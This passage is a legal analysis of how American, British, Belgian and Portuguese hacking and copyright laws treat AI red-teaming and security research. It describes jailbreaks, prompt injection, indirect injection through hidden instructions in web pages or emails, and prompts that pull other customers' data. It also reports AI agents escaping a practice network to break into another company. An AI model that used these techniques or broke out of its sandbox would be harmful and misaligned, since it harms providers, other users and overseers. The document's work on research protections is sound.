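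That left OpenEvidence's case against Doximity itself. *Health Tech Startup Alleges Doximity Used Prompt Injection* recounts the allegation that Doximity's engineers posed as doctors to get the system to reveal proprietary code. Judge Richard Stearns has let the computer fraud claim go ahead, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence, Doximity Advance Dispute Over AI Platform Access*. He has not found that Doximity broke the law, and few safety testers are trying to copy a competitor's product. Still, the ruling shows that a developer's claim of this type can proceed far enough to be expensive to defend.

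A second case concerns Perplexity's web browser, which has an AI assistant that can shop in a user's Amazon account when the user asks it to. Amazon sued. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that a federal judge granted a preliminary injunction in March 2026, relying on an earlier case, *Power Ventures*, and on Amazon having sent a cease-and-desist letter.

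The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, disagreed. It found that Perplexity had not accessed Amazon's computers because it was the user's own device that contacted Amazon, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). The judges said they were not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (quoted in Wilson Sonsini, *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision*, 2026). They were reviewing an early order, not a final judgment (Cooley, *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, 2026).

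By the same reasoning, when a tester runs a company's red-teaming software on their own laptop, the tester is probably the one accessing the chatbot, and the company may not be. The ruling is much less useful to a supplier that sends attack prompts from its own servers.

The decision also does not help testers who carry on after a provider has told them to stop. If Perplexity had not accessed Amazon's servers, the letter could not make its access unlawful, but a tester typing prompts into a chatbot would struggle to argue that they had not accessed the provider's servers. Under the Department of Justice's *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* (2022), the charging policy in its manual for federal prosecutors, breaking a contract does not automatically end a user's authorisation, but a clear written notice that the user has received and understood does. A researcher who opens a second account after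 such a notice therefore takes a much bigger risk than one who breaks the same terms on an account that is still open.

### Other users' data and the host server

Suppose the researcher in test A finds that a certain prompt makes the chatbot fetch another customer's conversations. The provider's software keeps each customer's data separate, and the researcher's login opens only one account. Both readings of *Van Buren* point towards liability, because the researcher got past a technical barrier to reach another customer's data. It should make no difference that the attack was a request in ordinary English. The Department of Justice gives almost the same example of a case it would still bring, in which someone with permission to use one account on a web service gets into another person's.

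The same applies if the chatbot can run code and the tester uses it to read files on the provider's server, because the chatbot is then only the tool the tester used to open them.

Lack of intent helps a tester who comes across a stranger's records by accident. It no longer helps if the tester repeats the prompt to see how many more will appear. Testers can usually demonstrate the flaw with two accounts of their own, without exposing other customers' records, although the provider might still say that it never allowed the test.

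Private data that a model has memorised from its training material is a harder case, because no separate account or file may be involved. Albert and colleagues find the law unclear here too. If a test reaches an unrelated company's computers, Ballard Spahr (2026) points to the part of the Act that covers recklessly caused damage.

### Damage without unauthorised access

A valid account does not protect a tester from every part of the CFAA. Section 1030(a)(5)(A) covers anyone who knowingly sends a "program, information, code, or command" and thereby intentionally causes unauthorised damage to a protected computer, even if they had every right to use it. Damage means "any impairment to the integrity or availability" of data, a program, a system or information.

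In *Pulte Homes*, the Sixth Circuit treated damage and unauthorised access as separate questions. A trade union had organised a campaign of calls and emails against a housebuilder, which said it could no longer send and receive messages properly. The court held that this could amount to damage, but it threw out the claims that required unauthorised access because the company had not adequately alleged that the union lacked permission to email it.

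Most jailbreaks cause no damage in this sense. Courts have generally held that leaking confidential information does not impair it, and a bad answer in the tester's own chat leaves the model unchanged for everyone else. The risk is greater if the tester sends enough automated prompts to slow the service down, or plants something that changes the answers other customers get. Albert and colleagues think either could count, though it may be difficult to prove that a particular prompt caused a lasting change in a system as unpredictable as a language model. The prosecution would also have to show that the tester meant to cause the damage, so a badly configured script that overloads a server by mistake should not be enough for this offence. Two related offences cover reckless or unintended damage, but only where the person had no authorisation to access the computer.

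In an indirect prompt injection, testers don't contact the model themselves. They hide instructions in a web page or email and wait for somebody's AI assistant to read them. Albert and colleagues think that liability is less likely here, since an innocent user unknowingly does the accessing. A prosecutor could argue that the user was only the tester's instrument, but Albert and colleagues describe that theory as novel. It might work better under California's hacking law, where the Ninth Circuit focused in the Perplexity case on the person "accessing or causing the access".

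A tester could also argue that the First Amendment protects a prompt written in plain English, but the best precedent offers little support. In 2008 Boston's transit authority tried to stop students from giving a talk at DEF CON about how to ride the subway for free, claiming that the talk would be a harmful transmission under the CFAA. The judge suggested at a hearing that the authority was reading the law too broadly, but the parties settled before he could write an opinion. A talk to an audience is also easier to defend as speech than a prompt whose only purpose is to make a machine do something.

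### When a developer can sue

A developer suing under the CFAA over unauthorised access would normally have to prove the same violation as a prosecutor, though to a lower standard of proof, and show at least $5,000 in loss. Loss includes the reasonable cost of responding to an offence, assessing the damage and restoring the system, as well as revenue lost because the service was interrupted. A few days of investigation by well-paid engineers could easily cost that much.

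In *Van Buren*, the Supreme Court suggested that loss should mean technological harm of the kind that hacking usually causes. McCarthy's *Tenth Circuit Broadens CFAA ‘Loss’ Beyond Technological Harm* explains that lower courts disagree about how far to apply this. In January 2026, the Tenth Circuit revived a claim in a dispute between two pest control companies, which IP Update covers in *Case exterminated too soon* (2026). According to FindLaw, it did so because the Act does not require a claimant to plead loss from a technological harm. The ruling makes the loss requirement easier to meet in the states that court covers, but a developer must still show unauthorised access. A provider that is merely embarrassed by a jailbreak therefore still has a weak claim under the CFAA, though it may have a better one for breach of contract.

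Developers may still describe clever prompting as hacking. When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, OpenAI told the court in 2024 that the newspaper had "hacked" ChatGPT with deceptive prompts. OpenAI said this as part of its defence and did not bring a CFAA claim, but an independent researcher who received a letter with similar language might well abandon the project before finding out whether the argument was legally sound.

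### The Justice Department's promise

The 2022 charging policy gives testers two kinds of protection. The better known one is for research. Prosecutors "should decline prosecution" if the available evidence shows that a person carried out, and intended to carry out, good-faith security research. The definition has three conditions:

- The person accessed the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a "security flaw or vulnerability" in good faith.
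- They worked in a way designed to avoid harm to individuals or the public.
- They used the results mainly to promote the security or safety of that type of device, machine or online service, or of the people who use it.

The word "solely" could exclude someone who also wanted a bounty or publicity, but the policy's only example of bad faith is looking for security holes in order to extort money from the owner.

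The second protection applies to everyone, researcher or not. Prosecutors will not charge anyone with exceeding authorised access unless code or configuration divided the computer into areas and the person was completely barred from the one they reached. A division that exists only in the terms of service is not enough. For federal prosecutors, this largely settles the question that footnote 8 of *Van Buren* left open. The protection also seems to cover test A, because a filter that blocks some answers and allows others does not obviously create a separate area of the computer, let alone one from which the user is barred in all circumstances. A prosecutor could point out that the policy accepts a failed technical barrier as evidence that a person knew they lacked permission, but would still need to identify the area behind the barrier.

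The policy imposes some internal checks on prosecutors. They must consult the Department's computer crime section before they bring CFAA charges, and if that section recommends against a charge of exceeding access, they need approval from the Deputy Attorney General's office.

Like other charging policies, the Justice Department's policy on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) gives an accused tester no rights to enforce. Under its terms, nobody may rely on it "to create a right or benefit". It guides only federal prosecutors, so it does not stop a state prosecutor from using the state's own hacking law. It also does not affect private lawsuits, as Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* points out, which is a serious gap for a tester who mainly worries about being sued by the developer.

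### Is testing for bias "security" research?

The policy's protection for research may exclude much AI testing. Geiger and Chopra, writing for the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, warn that testing for problems such as discrimination, toxicity, inaccuracy and synthetic intimate images is not necessarily "security" or "safety" work. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) similarly objects that AI safety and trustworthiness researchers lack the Justice Department safeguards that researchers who study ordinary software have.

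A tester has to meet all three of the policy's conditions. The third gives some support to someone testing a chatbot that encourages self-harm, because it mentions "safety" as well as security, and such a chatbot is plainly unsafe for its users. But the first condition requires a security flaw or vulnerability.

The Department seems to accept that there is a problem. According to Geiger and Chopra, it wrote to the Copyright Office during the 2024 review of copyright exemptions, calling for specific legal protection for AI research, and announced that it was exploring CFAA protection for people who disclose AI flaws. Neither step is a decision not to prosecute. An August 2026 post by the disclosure campaign disclose.io, *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*, still described the federal policy as one for good-faith security research.

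Bias testers may need the research protection less than security testers do. They usually work through an ordinary account and read the answers to their own questions, so the rule against charges based on terms of service should cover them whatever they are looking for. But if a court decided that a content filter was a gate, they would have crossed it, and they could not be sure that the policy's promise to researchers applied to them.

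### How state AI laws define a cyberattack

States have begun writing their own definitions of a cyberattack into laws that regulate developers of the most powerful models. The disclose.io post examines ten such measures in seven states, four of which (California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut) have each enacted one. The measures require large developers to plan for catastrophic risks and report serious incidents. None creates an offence for researchers or makes them liable.

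Michigan's proposed HB 4668 lists "a cyberattack conducted by or assisted by a foundation model" as a critical risk, wording that does not distinguish a criminal from a tester who has the consent of the target's owner. Connecticut's Public Act 26-15, whose provisions for these developers took effect on 1 October 2026, counts access as a cyberattack only if it corrupts data or a system, or makes either less available, and the person had no authorisation or went beyond what the owner had granted. A hired penetration tester who uses a model and stays within the agreed scope is therefore outside the Connecticut definition.

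Neither measure is aimed at work on that scale. Michigan's threshold is more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, and Connecticut's is more than 50. Damage of more than $1 billion also meets the threshold in either state. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* raises a concern about how developers will comply. A company that must show it has reduced the risk of cyberattacks has another reason to make its model refuse anything that looks like hacking, including requests from testers. The post calls this an inference, and providers were refusing such requests before these laws existed. When Hugging Face investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, the safety filters on commercial models blocked its first attempts, and its staff had to use an open model on their own machines.

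Even Connecticut's definition protects a tester less than a safe harbour would. It excludes authorised tests from the risks that a developer must plan for, but the developer can still treat those tests as misuse and close the account. A safe harbour would forbid that, and none of the ten measures has one. The definition also borrows the CFAA's idea of exceeding authorisation, so it raises the same dispute over what that means for someone who jailbreaks a chatbot uninvited. It would not be a defence to a charge under the CFAA or a state hacking law, because it only defines a term in a law about developers' duties.

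These definitions may not last. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would stop states from imposing new substantive duties on AI developers in the areas it covers. The bill doesn't protect security research either.

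## Good-faith research defences in British and European hacking law

The US Justice Department's policy on good-faith testing only guides prosecutors. Belgium and Portugal have written a similar standard into law, which courts must apply. Their conduct-based defences depend on why the tester looked for flaws, how far they went, and whom they told, so a student can qualify on the same terms as a large security firm. Britain has no such defence, although ministers have promised one.

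### What the Computer Misuse Act forbids

Britain's main hacking law is the *Computer Misuse Act 1990*. A person commits its basic offence, in section 1, by causing a computer to perform any function with intent to get access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. The person need not succeed, take anything or do any damage. The Act's other offences are more serious or deal with hacking tools.

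| Section | What the person does | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tries to get access that they know is unauthorised | 2 years |
| 2 | Commits the section 1 offence in order to commit or assist a more serious crime | 5 years |
| 3 | Does something to a computer that they know is unauthorised, intending to impair a computer, program or data, or reckless about doing so | 10 years |
| 3ZA | Does a knowingly unauthorised act that causes or risks serious damage, for example to human welfare or national security, intending that damage or reckless about it | 14 years, or life in the gravest cases |
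| 3A | Makes, supplies or obtains a tool for use in an offence under section 1, 3 or 3ZA | 2 years |

Section 3A covers any program or data in electronic form, which is wide enough to include an attack script or a saved prompt. Supplying one is an offence if the supplier believes somebody is likely to use it to commit one of the listed offences. Publishing a prompt that gives access to other customers' files is therefore much riskier than publishing one that gets a chatbot to tell offensive jokes.

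Under section 17 of the Act, access is unauthorised if the person is not entitled to control access "of the kind in question" and has no consent to it from anyone who is. The definition does not mention motive. Consent to one kind of access does not extend to another. In *Allison* (1999), the House of Lords held that an American Express employee's permission to view the customer accounts assigned to her did not cover the others she had opened.

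The knowledge requirement gives a hired tester some protection. If a client approves a test of a system that it turns out not to control, a tester who honestly believed the approval was valid did not know that the access was unauthorised. The Iowa testers would have had a good answer to a section 1 charge on this basis if they had broken into a computer in Britain instead of a courthouse in Iowa. The requirement does not protect an uninvited researcher who knows that nobody agreed to the access.

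The law is less certain in Britain than in the United States for the researcher in test A, who jailbreaks a chatbot from a valid account, because Britain has no equivalent of the *Van Buren* ruling. A prosecutor could argue that the provider agreed to ordinary use, and that a jailbreak forbidden by its terms is a different kind of access. The researcher would reply that they used the same login and prompt box as every other customer. *Bignell* (1997) supports the researcher, because an English court acquitted two police officers who had obtained vehicle records for private reasons, but the House of Lords later criticised part of the reasoning.

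Section 3 could also apply to jailbreaks. It covers impairing the operation of a program, even temporarily, and a jailbreak is meant to stop a safety filter from working. Applying it this way would stretch a provision written with viruses and sabotage in mind, but nothing in the wording clearly rules it out.

The Act applies to a tester in London who attacks a server in California, and to a tester abroad who attacks a server in London. It can also apply to a British national when both the tester and the computer are outside the UK, but only if the conduct is a crime where it happens. A British researcher working in Belgium on a Belgian computer might therefore avoid committing the British offence by meeting the Belgian conditions.

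The official version of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, updated to 10 September 2026, contains no defence for research, though it preserves certain official powers of search and seizure. Unauthorised access can be an offence under the Act even if it served the public.

Prosecutors can still decide that a case is not in the public interest. According to The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*, a senior police officer told one researcher, whose company works with the police, not to worry about having accessed a criminal's network because the Crown Prosecution Service would take the public interest into account. Researchers object that they cannot get professional insurance or instruct colleagues based on such a remark. Simon Whittaker, a security consultant in Belfast, has said that police came to his door after somebody wrongly linked his research to the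 2017 WannaCry attack.

### The promised British defence

The government has been reviewing the Act since 2021. CyberUp, an industry campaign to reform the Act, said in a submission to the UK Parliament that Sir Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, had recommended a statutory public interest defence for security researchers. It said the Chancellor had promised in the 2023 Budget to carry out all of Vallance's recommendations.

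When no government bill followed, members of both Houses tried to add the reform to other bills. CyberUp Campaign's *Latest News* records attempts on the Criminal Justice Bill, the Data (Use and Access) Bill, the Crime and Policing Bill, and the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The sponsors withdrew their proposals from the last three. One clause debated on 24 February 2026 would only have required ministers to review within a year whether a defence was needed, according to TheyWorkForYou's *New Clause 18* (2026).

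On 3 December 2025, Security Minister Dan Jarvis told a *Financial Times* conference that the government wanted to change the Computer Misuse Act. Computing's *Government to reform Computer Misuse Act* called this a formal pledge to protect researchers who find and report vulnerabilities, provided they comply with certain safeguards. CyberUp, which campaigns for reform, wrote more cautiously that the government was "looking at" a defence. Computer Weekly's *Computer Misuse Act reform to move forward in National Security Bill* reported that the King's Speech of May 2026 included reform of the Act in a new National Security Bill.

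On 3 December 2026, a year after Jarvis's speech, that bill still had not been published, so British testers had only the promise of a defence. Martin (2026), in *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements*, called the bill "forthcoming". In the press release he was covering, the Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world* (2026), the government said it would use the bill to ban some ransomware payments but did not mention a defence for researchers. The similarly named *National Security (State Threats) Act 2026*, which Parliament had already passed, is a separate law.

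People briefed on the plans described them to The Record in May 2026, and the details may have changed since. The defence would cover only scanning internet-connected systems. A researcher would have to stop as soon as they identified a vulnerability, without confirming that it was real or assessing its severity. They would also have to be a British national accredited by the UK Cyber Security Council and do the work personally. About 300 people held that accreditation, or 0.4% of a workforce of nearly 70,000.

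This plan combines a conduct-based defence with a test of who the researcher is. Jen Ellis, a cyber policy consultant who advises the government, said that restrictions based on who the researcher is would "criminalise the individual, not the act". CyberUp's alternative would focus mainly on the act. The criteria in its framework, set out in Computer Weekly's *CYBERUK ’26* (2026), include whether the benefit of the work outweighed the harm, whether the researcher took reasonable steps to reduce the risk, and whether they acted with honest intent. The framework also includes a test of competence, which is closer to the government's approach but need not depend on a certificate.

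The government's reported version would do very little for AI red teaming. Sending prompts to a chatbot is not scanning, and testers can identify a jailbreak only by using it. The requirement to work personally would be a problem for anyone who uses one model to attack another. According to The Record, the proposals did not address autonomous AI tools.

### The Belgian and Portuguese conditions

Belgium's exemption has applied since February 2023. In October 2024 it became part of the Belgian law implementing NIS2, the European Union's directive on the security of networks and information systems. Portugal's version is in Decree-Law 125/2025, which also implements the directive. The government published the decree on 4 December 2025, and it was due to take effect on 3 April 2026, according to Ciberia's *New Cybersecurity Law in Portugal*.

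Neither law generally requires the owner's prior consent, which is their main advantage over a company safe harbour, but both set other conditions. According to Computer Weekly, Portugal accepts that some security work has to happen without explicit permission and may go further than the researcher expected.

| Condition | Belgium | Portugal |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | No fraudulent intent and no intent to harm | Only to find vulnerabilities that the tester did not create, and to improve security by disclosing them |
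| Proportionality | Nothing beyond what is needed to confirm and report the flaw | Nothing beyond what is needed to find the flaw; no denial-of-service attacks, malware, phishing or password theft |
| Notification | The organisation responsible for the system, and the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium | The system's owner, the national cybersecurity centre and anyone responsible for personal data involved |
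| Deadline | A short notice within 24 hours of discovery and a full report within 72 hours | Immediately |
| Payment | No separate ban, but demanding money for the details suggests fraudulent intent | No financial gain beyond normal professional pay |
| Data | No fixed period for deletion | Keep it confidential and delete it within ten days of the fix |

Belgian researchers also need the Centre's agreement before they publish a flaw, and a written agreement before they test certain sensitive bodies, such as the police and the intelligence services. A tester relying on either law should work from the official text, because English summaries leave out exceptions that may decide a case.

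The deadlines suit a conventional software bug better than an AI flaw. A tester may find hundreds of successful prompts in an afternoon, and it is unclear whether each one is a new vulnerability with its own 24-hour deadline. Portugal's ten-day period for deleting data begins when the owner fixes the problem. If an AI flaw has no known fix, that period might never begin, and the tester would have to keep the data confidential for as long as they held it.

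In November 2024 Germany's justice ministry published a draft law that took a similar approach. Looking for a security flaw would not count as unauthorised access if the researcher intended to report it and went no further than necessary. The governing coalition collapsed within days, and the draft did not pass in that parliament. CyberUp's 2026 report lists Germany among the countries that already protect researchers, but the 2024 draft does not support that claim, and a tester there should look for an enacted provision before relying on the claim.

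### The three tests under these conditions

In Test A, the jailbroken chatbot, the tester needs an exemption from hacking law only if breaking the provider's rules from a valid account counts as unauthorised access. To qualify for one, they have to show that they were looking for a vulnerability. The NIS2 directive defines a vulnerability as a weakness or flaw in a technology product or service that a cyber threat can exploit, and EU law defines a cyber threat broadly enough to include harm to users and other people.

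A prompt that fetches another customer's conversations clearly reveals such a flaw. The tester would have to stop after confirming it and report it on time. A prompt that produces bomb instructions is harder to classify. It fits the wording, because a malicious user could exploit the weakness and somebody could get hurt. But the directive is about the security of systems, and a chatbot that writes dangerous text may still be running normally with its data intact. A racist answer to an innocent question fits even less well, because nobody has attacked anything.

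This uncertainty matters most when a tester crosses a technical barrier to study a model's answers. Suppose they find a way into an unreleased model and test it for racial bias. The way in is a vulnerability, which they may be able to report under these laws. But the hours they then spend asking the model about job applicants are not necessary to confirm that the vulnerability exists.

Proportionality also limits how many times researchers can repeat an attack. Language models give different answers to the same prompt, so one success may be a fluke and some repetition is reasonable. Sending thousands of automated prompts to a live service to measure the attack's success rate precisely would be much harder to justify, especially if they slowed the service for other customers.

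The Belgian and Portuguese exemptions do not cover the illegal images in Test B. They excuse intrusion, and a tester who runs a downloaded model on their own computer has not intruded on anything. Portugal's requirement to delete data does not help either, because deleting an image does not undo the offence of making it. Sending the image to the authorities as proof could be a further offence.

**Test C, the agent with network access.** These laws are most useful when a test deliberately reaches a stranger's computer. In Belgium, a researcher who directs an agent to look for flaws in a hospital's public website could qualify for protection without asking the hospital first, if they keep the agent within the law's limits and report what it finds.

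An accidental break-in is different because nobody set out to improve the victim's security. For example, an agent might leave its practice network and break into another company to finish its exercise. The tester also cannot report the break-in on time if they do not know about it, and an agent that installs malware along the way fails Portugal's conditions whatever its operator intended.

Under British law, the operator may not have committed an offence at all. A law firm writing on Mondaq about the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents points out that the Computer Misuse Act refers to a "person", which an AI system is not. The firm goes too far in suggesting that the Act therefore won't apply, because a human who uses an agent to break in is still a person causing a computer to perform a function. But that human must have intended the access and known that it was unauthorised, and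 someone who honestly thought the agent could not get out had neither that intent nor that knowledge.

### Would criminals hide behind the defence?

The British government reportedly fears that a broad defence would give malicious hackers legal cover. An intruder caught in a system could say they were looking for flaws and about to report them, much as the GTG-1002 hackers claimed to be doing defensive testing.

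However, a judge does not have to rely on the intruder's word. The judge can check the date of any report to the owner or the national centre, and the system's logs may show whether the person stopped after confirming the flaw or went on to copy a database. Glen Mangham, who copied Facebook's source code and reported nothing, would have failed both tests. Under the Belgian conditions, the missing report alone would have defeated his claim to be an ethical hacker.

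These checks do not catch everyone. Someone arrested two hours after a break-in can still claim that they meant to report it within 24 hours. A more careful thief could steal the data, report the break-in promptly, and hope that the logs do not show the copying. Notification is therefore much better at exposing people who kept quiet than people who reported. When someone did report, the court has to rely on evidence of what they did inside the system, as in any other hacking case.

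British industry argues that Belgium, France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United States all have less restrictive rules and that none has reported difficulty in prosecuting cybercriminals as a result, according to The Record. This is somewhat reassuring, but the claim comes from people campaigning for the change, and the five countries' protections differ. The American one is mostly a charging policy. Belgium is the better comparison because its exemption is in a statute and has been in force for more than three years.

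## Copyright law's ban on breaking technical locks

The United States has a written exemption for good-faith security research, but it belongs to copyright law and gives no protection against hacking charges. It is an exception to Section 1201 of title 17 of the US Code, which Congress added in 1998 through the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). Section 1201 bans people from getting round a technical lock that "effectively controls access to" a copyrighted work, as the Library of Congress summarises it. Congress was thinking of locks on films, music and software. AI products are largely software, so a tester who gets past a lock on one may break this law as well as the CFAA.

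### How liability arises without copying

The legal term for a technical lock is "technological protection measure". ARL's *Accessible Works Act of 2026*, a briefing from an American association of research libraries, gives encryption and password protection as examples. Under the copyright statute, a measure counts if it ordinarily requires information or a process, applied with the copyright owner's authority, to gain access to the work. Circumventing it means decrypting the work, or otherwise avoiding, bypassing, removing, deactivating or impairing the measure, without that authority. This definition worries AI testers because a jailbreak can fairly be described as bypassing a safety filter.

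A tester can violate the ban without copying anything. As ARL points out, the ban applies even if their use of the work would otherwise be lawful. If a researcher decrypts the model file in a phone app to see how it works, the decryption itself is the violation, whatever they do next.

Federal appeals courts disagree about whether Section 1201 requires a connection between breaking a lock and infringing copyright. In *Chamberlain v. Skylink* (2004), a case about garage door openers, the Federal Circuit required a reasonable connection. The Ninth Circuit rejected that requirement in *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010). MDY sold a program that played the online game World of Warcraft automatically and hid from the publisher's bot detector. The court decided that players did not infringe copyright by using the program, but still held MDY liable under Section 1201 for selling a tool that evaded an access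 control. Many large AI developers are in California, where federal trial courts must follow the Ninth Circuit.

Anyone injured by a violation can sue. Instead of proving their losses, they can ask for statutory damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention, so the total could grow quickly if a script repeats the act. Circumvention is a crime only if the person acted wilfully and for commercial advantage or private financial gain. This excludes most academic work, but a prosecutor might argue that a consultant's fee or a bug bounty is a financial gain. The maximum sentence for a first offence is five years in prison.

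Permission has to come from whoever owns the copyright in the locked work. A company that builds an app on somebody else's model can let a tester break the encryption on its own code, but it may have no right to let them unlock the model.

### Which parts of an AI service are locks?

Encryption is the clearest case. A developer that puts a model on phones or laptops may encrypt the file so that customers can run it but not inspect it, and a tester who decrypts it has done what Section 1201 describes. The section protects only copyrighted works, however, so the tester could still argue that a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, do not qualify because no human wrote them. The program code around the weights normally does qualify, so the argument helps only a tester who can reach the weights without also unlocking the code.

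How the ban applies to accounts is less clear. The Federal Register's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems for Access Control* (2021) gives a password needed to open a media file as an example of an access control, but a tester who logs in with their own password is using that control as intended. Courts have disagreed even about using someone else's password without permission. A federal court in New York held in 2004 that this was not circumvention, while one in California held in 2010 that it was.

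A rate limit caps how many prompts a customer can send in a given time. It slows down people who already have access, so it fits poorly under a law about gaining access. But part of the bot detector in *MDY* also applied to players who had already logged in, and the Ninth Circuit treated the detector as controlling access to the live game.

Content filters usually fit the ban worst of all. As under the CFAA, the problem is that a chatbot writes its bomb instructions on the spot, so the filter does not block access to an existing work. The developer's claim is stronger if the filter is meant to stop the model from repeating a memorised news article or song lyric, since somebody owns the copyright in that text.

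Online companies are still trying to extend Section 1201 to automated access. Google used it to sue SerpApi, which scrapes Google's search results. In July 2026 a judge dismissed the case but allowed Google to refile, according to Techdirt's *dmca 1201*. A safety researcher's software may have to get past similar barriers to send a chatbot thousands of automated prompts, even though the researcher is not reselling anyone's data.

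### The exemption for security research

Congress wrote several permanent exemptions into Section 1201. One is for security testing, but it requires authorisation from the owner or operator of the computer. For uses these do not cover, Congress set up a review every three years in which people can petition for temporary exemptions. The Copyright Office collects evidence for and against each petition and must consult the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency in the Commerce Department. The Register of Copyrights, who runs the Office, then recommends which exemptions to grant, and the Librarian of Congress decides. An exemption granted this way lasts three years unless the Librarian renews it.

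Paragraph (b)(18) of the U.S. Copyright Office's *§ 201.40 Exemptions to prohibition against circumvention* (title 37 of the Code of Federal Regulations) temporarily exempts good-faith security research on computer programs. Its definition of good-faith research is almost the same as the one in the Justice Department's charging policy, but it adds two conditions. The tester must work on a device they acquired lawfully, or on a computer or network whose owner or operator has authorised the work, and must not use or keep the results in a way that makes copyright infringement easier.

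The condition about devices treats AI on a device differently from AI in the cloud. Somebody who buys a phone can decrypt the model on it to look for security flaws without asking anyone. A hosted chatbot runs on the provider's computers, so the exemption applies only if the operator of those computers has agreed. The uninvited researcher in test A therefore cannot rely on the exemption, and neither can the operator of the agent in test C if the agent breaks a lock on a stranger's machine.

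Like the charging policy, the exemption requires the tester to be looking solely for security flaws. Suppose two researchers decrypt the same hiring model on laptops they own, one to check whether a hidden instruction in a CV can take control of the program, and the other to check whether the model marks down applicants with foreign names. The first is looking for a security flaw and clearly qualifies, but the second may not.

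Meeting all the conditions removes liability only for circumvention. The regulation expressly provides that qualifying research may still incur liability under other laws, including the CFAA, and that the exemption is no defence to that liability. In test B, for instance, a tester might lawfully decrypt an image model to investigate a security flaw and then commit a serious crime by making it produce an illegal image.

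Section 1201 separately bans trafficking in products and services for circumvention, and the Librarian of Congress cannot grant exemptions from that ban, according to the Federal Register. A researcher may therefore be allowed to break the encryption on their own device but still violate the law by publishing the program they used.

### The 2024 request for an AI exemption

In the ninth review, which ended in October 2024, Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption that would let researchers get past access controls on generative AI platforms to study bias. He argued that biases in these models could perpetuate or worsen problems related to race, gender and ethnicity, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). His proposal also covered sharing the findings and techniques, but the Librarian probably had no power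 to exempt the sharing of a technique that took the form of a circumvention tool.

The proposal grew to cover "trustworthiness" research, including testing for sexually explicit outputs and outputs that infringe copyright, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*. The Copyright Office held a hearing on the proposal on 17 April 2024. HackerOne, the Hacking Policy Council and academic researchers filed comments in support, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub lays out copyright liability changes and upcoming DMCA review for developers* (2026). Members of Congress and the Justice Department, which would bring any criminal case under Section 1201, wrote in favour of specific legal protection for AI research. NTIA also supported enabling the research.

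The Hacking Policy Council, a coalition that works on the law of security research, submitted wording for a safe harbour. It also repeatedly asked the Copyright Office to confirm that ordinary AI testing techniques did not violate Section 1201, which undermined its case for the safe harbour. The Register can recommend an exemption only if the evidence shows that the ban will more likely than not interfere with lawful uses of a class of works over the next three years. If the ban does not apply to a technique, it is hard to show that it interferes with anyone who uses it.

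Shira Perlmutter, the Register, recommended against the exemption, largely for that reason. She found that the researchers' difficulties came from "third-party control of online platforms", not from Section 1201, so an exemption "would not ameliorate their concerns" (quoted in Levy, *Copyright Office Rejects Hacking Exemption for AI Bias Research*). She accepted that the research was important but thought Congress or another agency might be better placed to deal with it. The Librarian followed her recommendation.

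Her reasoning is persuasive when applied to researchers who lose their accounts. Because Midjourney ran the service, it could suspend the artist who was investigating its image generator, and no copyright exemption would have obliged it to restore his access. Her reasoning is less persuasive when applied to someone who needs to decrypt a model on their own laptop to test it for bias, because the obstacle is then Section 1201 itself rather than a platform.

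### Why supporters called it a partial win

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy described the result as a partial win for AI red teaming because of what Perlmutter's recommendation, the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), had to say about particular methods. By the Center's account, she concluded that none of these, on its own, violates Section 1201:

- using prompt injection or jailbreak prompts to get round a model's guardrails
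- opening a new account after the provider has suspended or banned the old one
- getting round a rate limit

This covers nearly everything the researcher in test A would normally do. If a provider threatens them with a DMCA lawsuit over a jailbreak, they can now point to the Copyright Office's view that the law does not apply. An exemption would have been narrower in one respect, because only people who met its conditions could have used it. The Register's interpretation concerns the technique, so it should apply equally to an academic, a hobbyist or a company's contractor.

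The bug-bounty firm Bugcrowd went further, claiming in a comment published by Security Magazine that good-faith researchers could use the listed techniques "without fear of reprisal under DMCA". That is too strong, because the recommendation explains why the Register refused an exemption, and a court could find her reading convincing but would not have to adopt it. The Ninth Circuit's treatment of the bot detector in *MDY* gives a provider a possible counterargument, particularly over rate limits. An exemption would have been firmer protection, because the statute itself gives it legal effect.

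Using the three techniques can still lead to a closed account, a contract claim or, after a clear written ban, a claim under the CFAA. The decision also did not help researchers who need to break actual technical locks. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy thinks Section 1201 probably still prohibits breaking encryption or other digital rights management for AI research that is not about security.

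### The review now under way

The tenth review (docket COLC-2026-0100) began on 9 June 2026 and will determine the exemptions for October 2027 to October 2030. The petition period closed on 24 August, and comments on renewals were due on 28 September. Blaze and Bellovin, in *Petition to Renew a Current Exemption Under 17 U.S.C. § 1201*, asked the Copyright Office to renew the security research exemption, and Specter filed a separate petition with the same title.

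The exemption now looks likely to be renewed. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), the Office announced on 28 October 2026 that the Register intended to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which had drawn serious opposition. But renewal does not change an exemption's scope, so anyone who wanted to extend this one from security flaws to bias or other harmful outputs had to petition separately for a new or expanded exemption by the August deadline.

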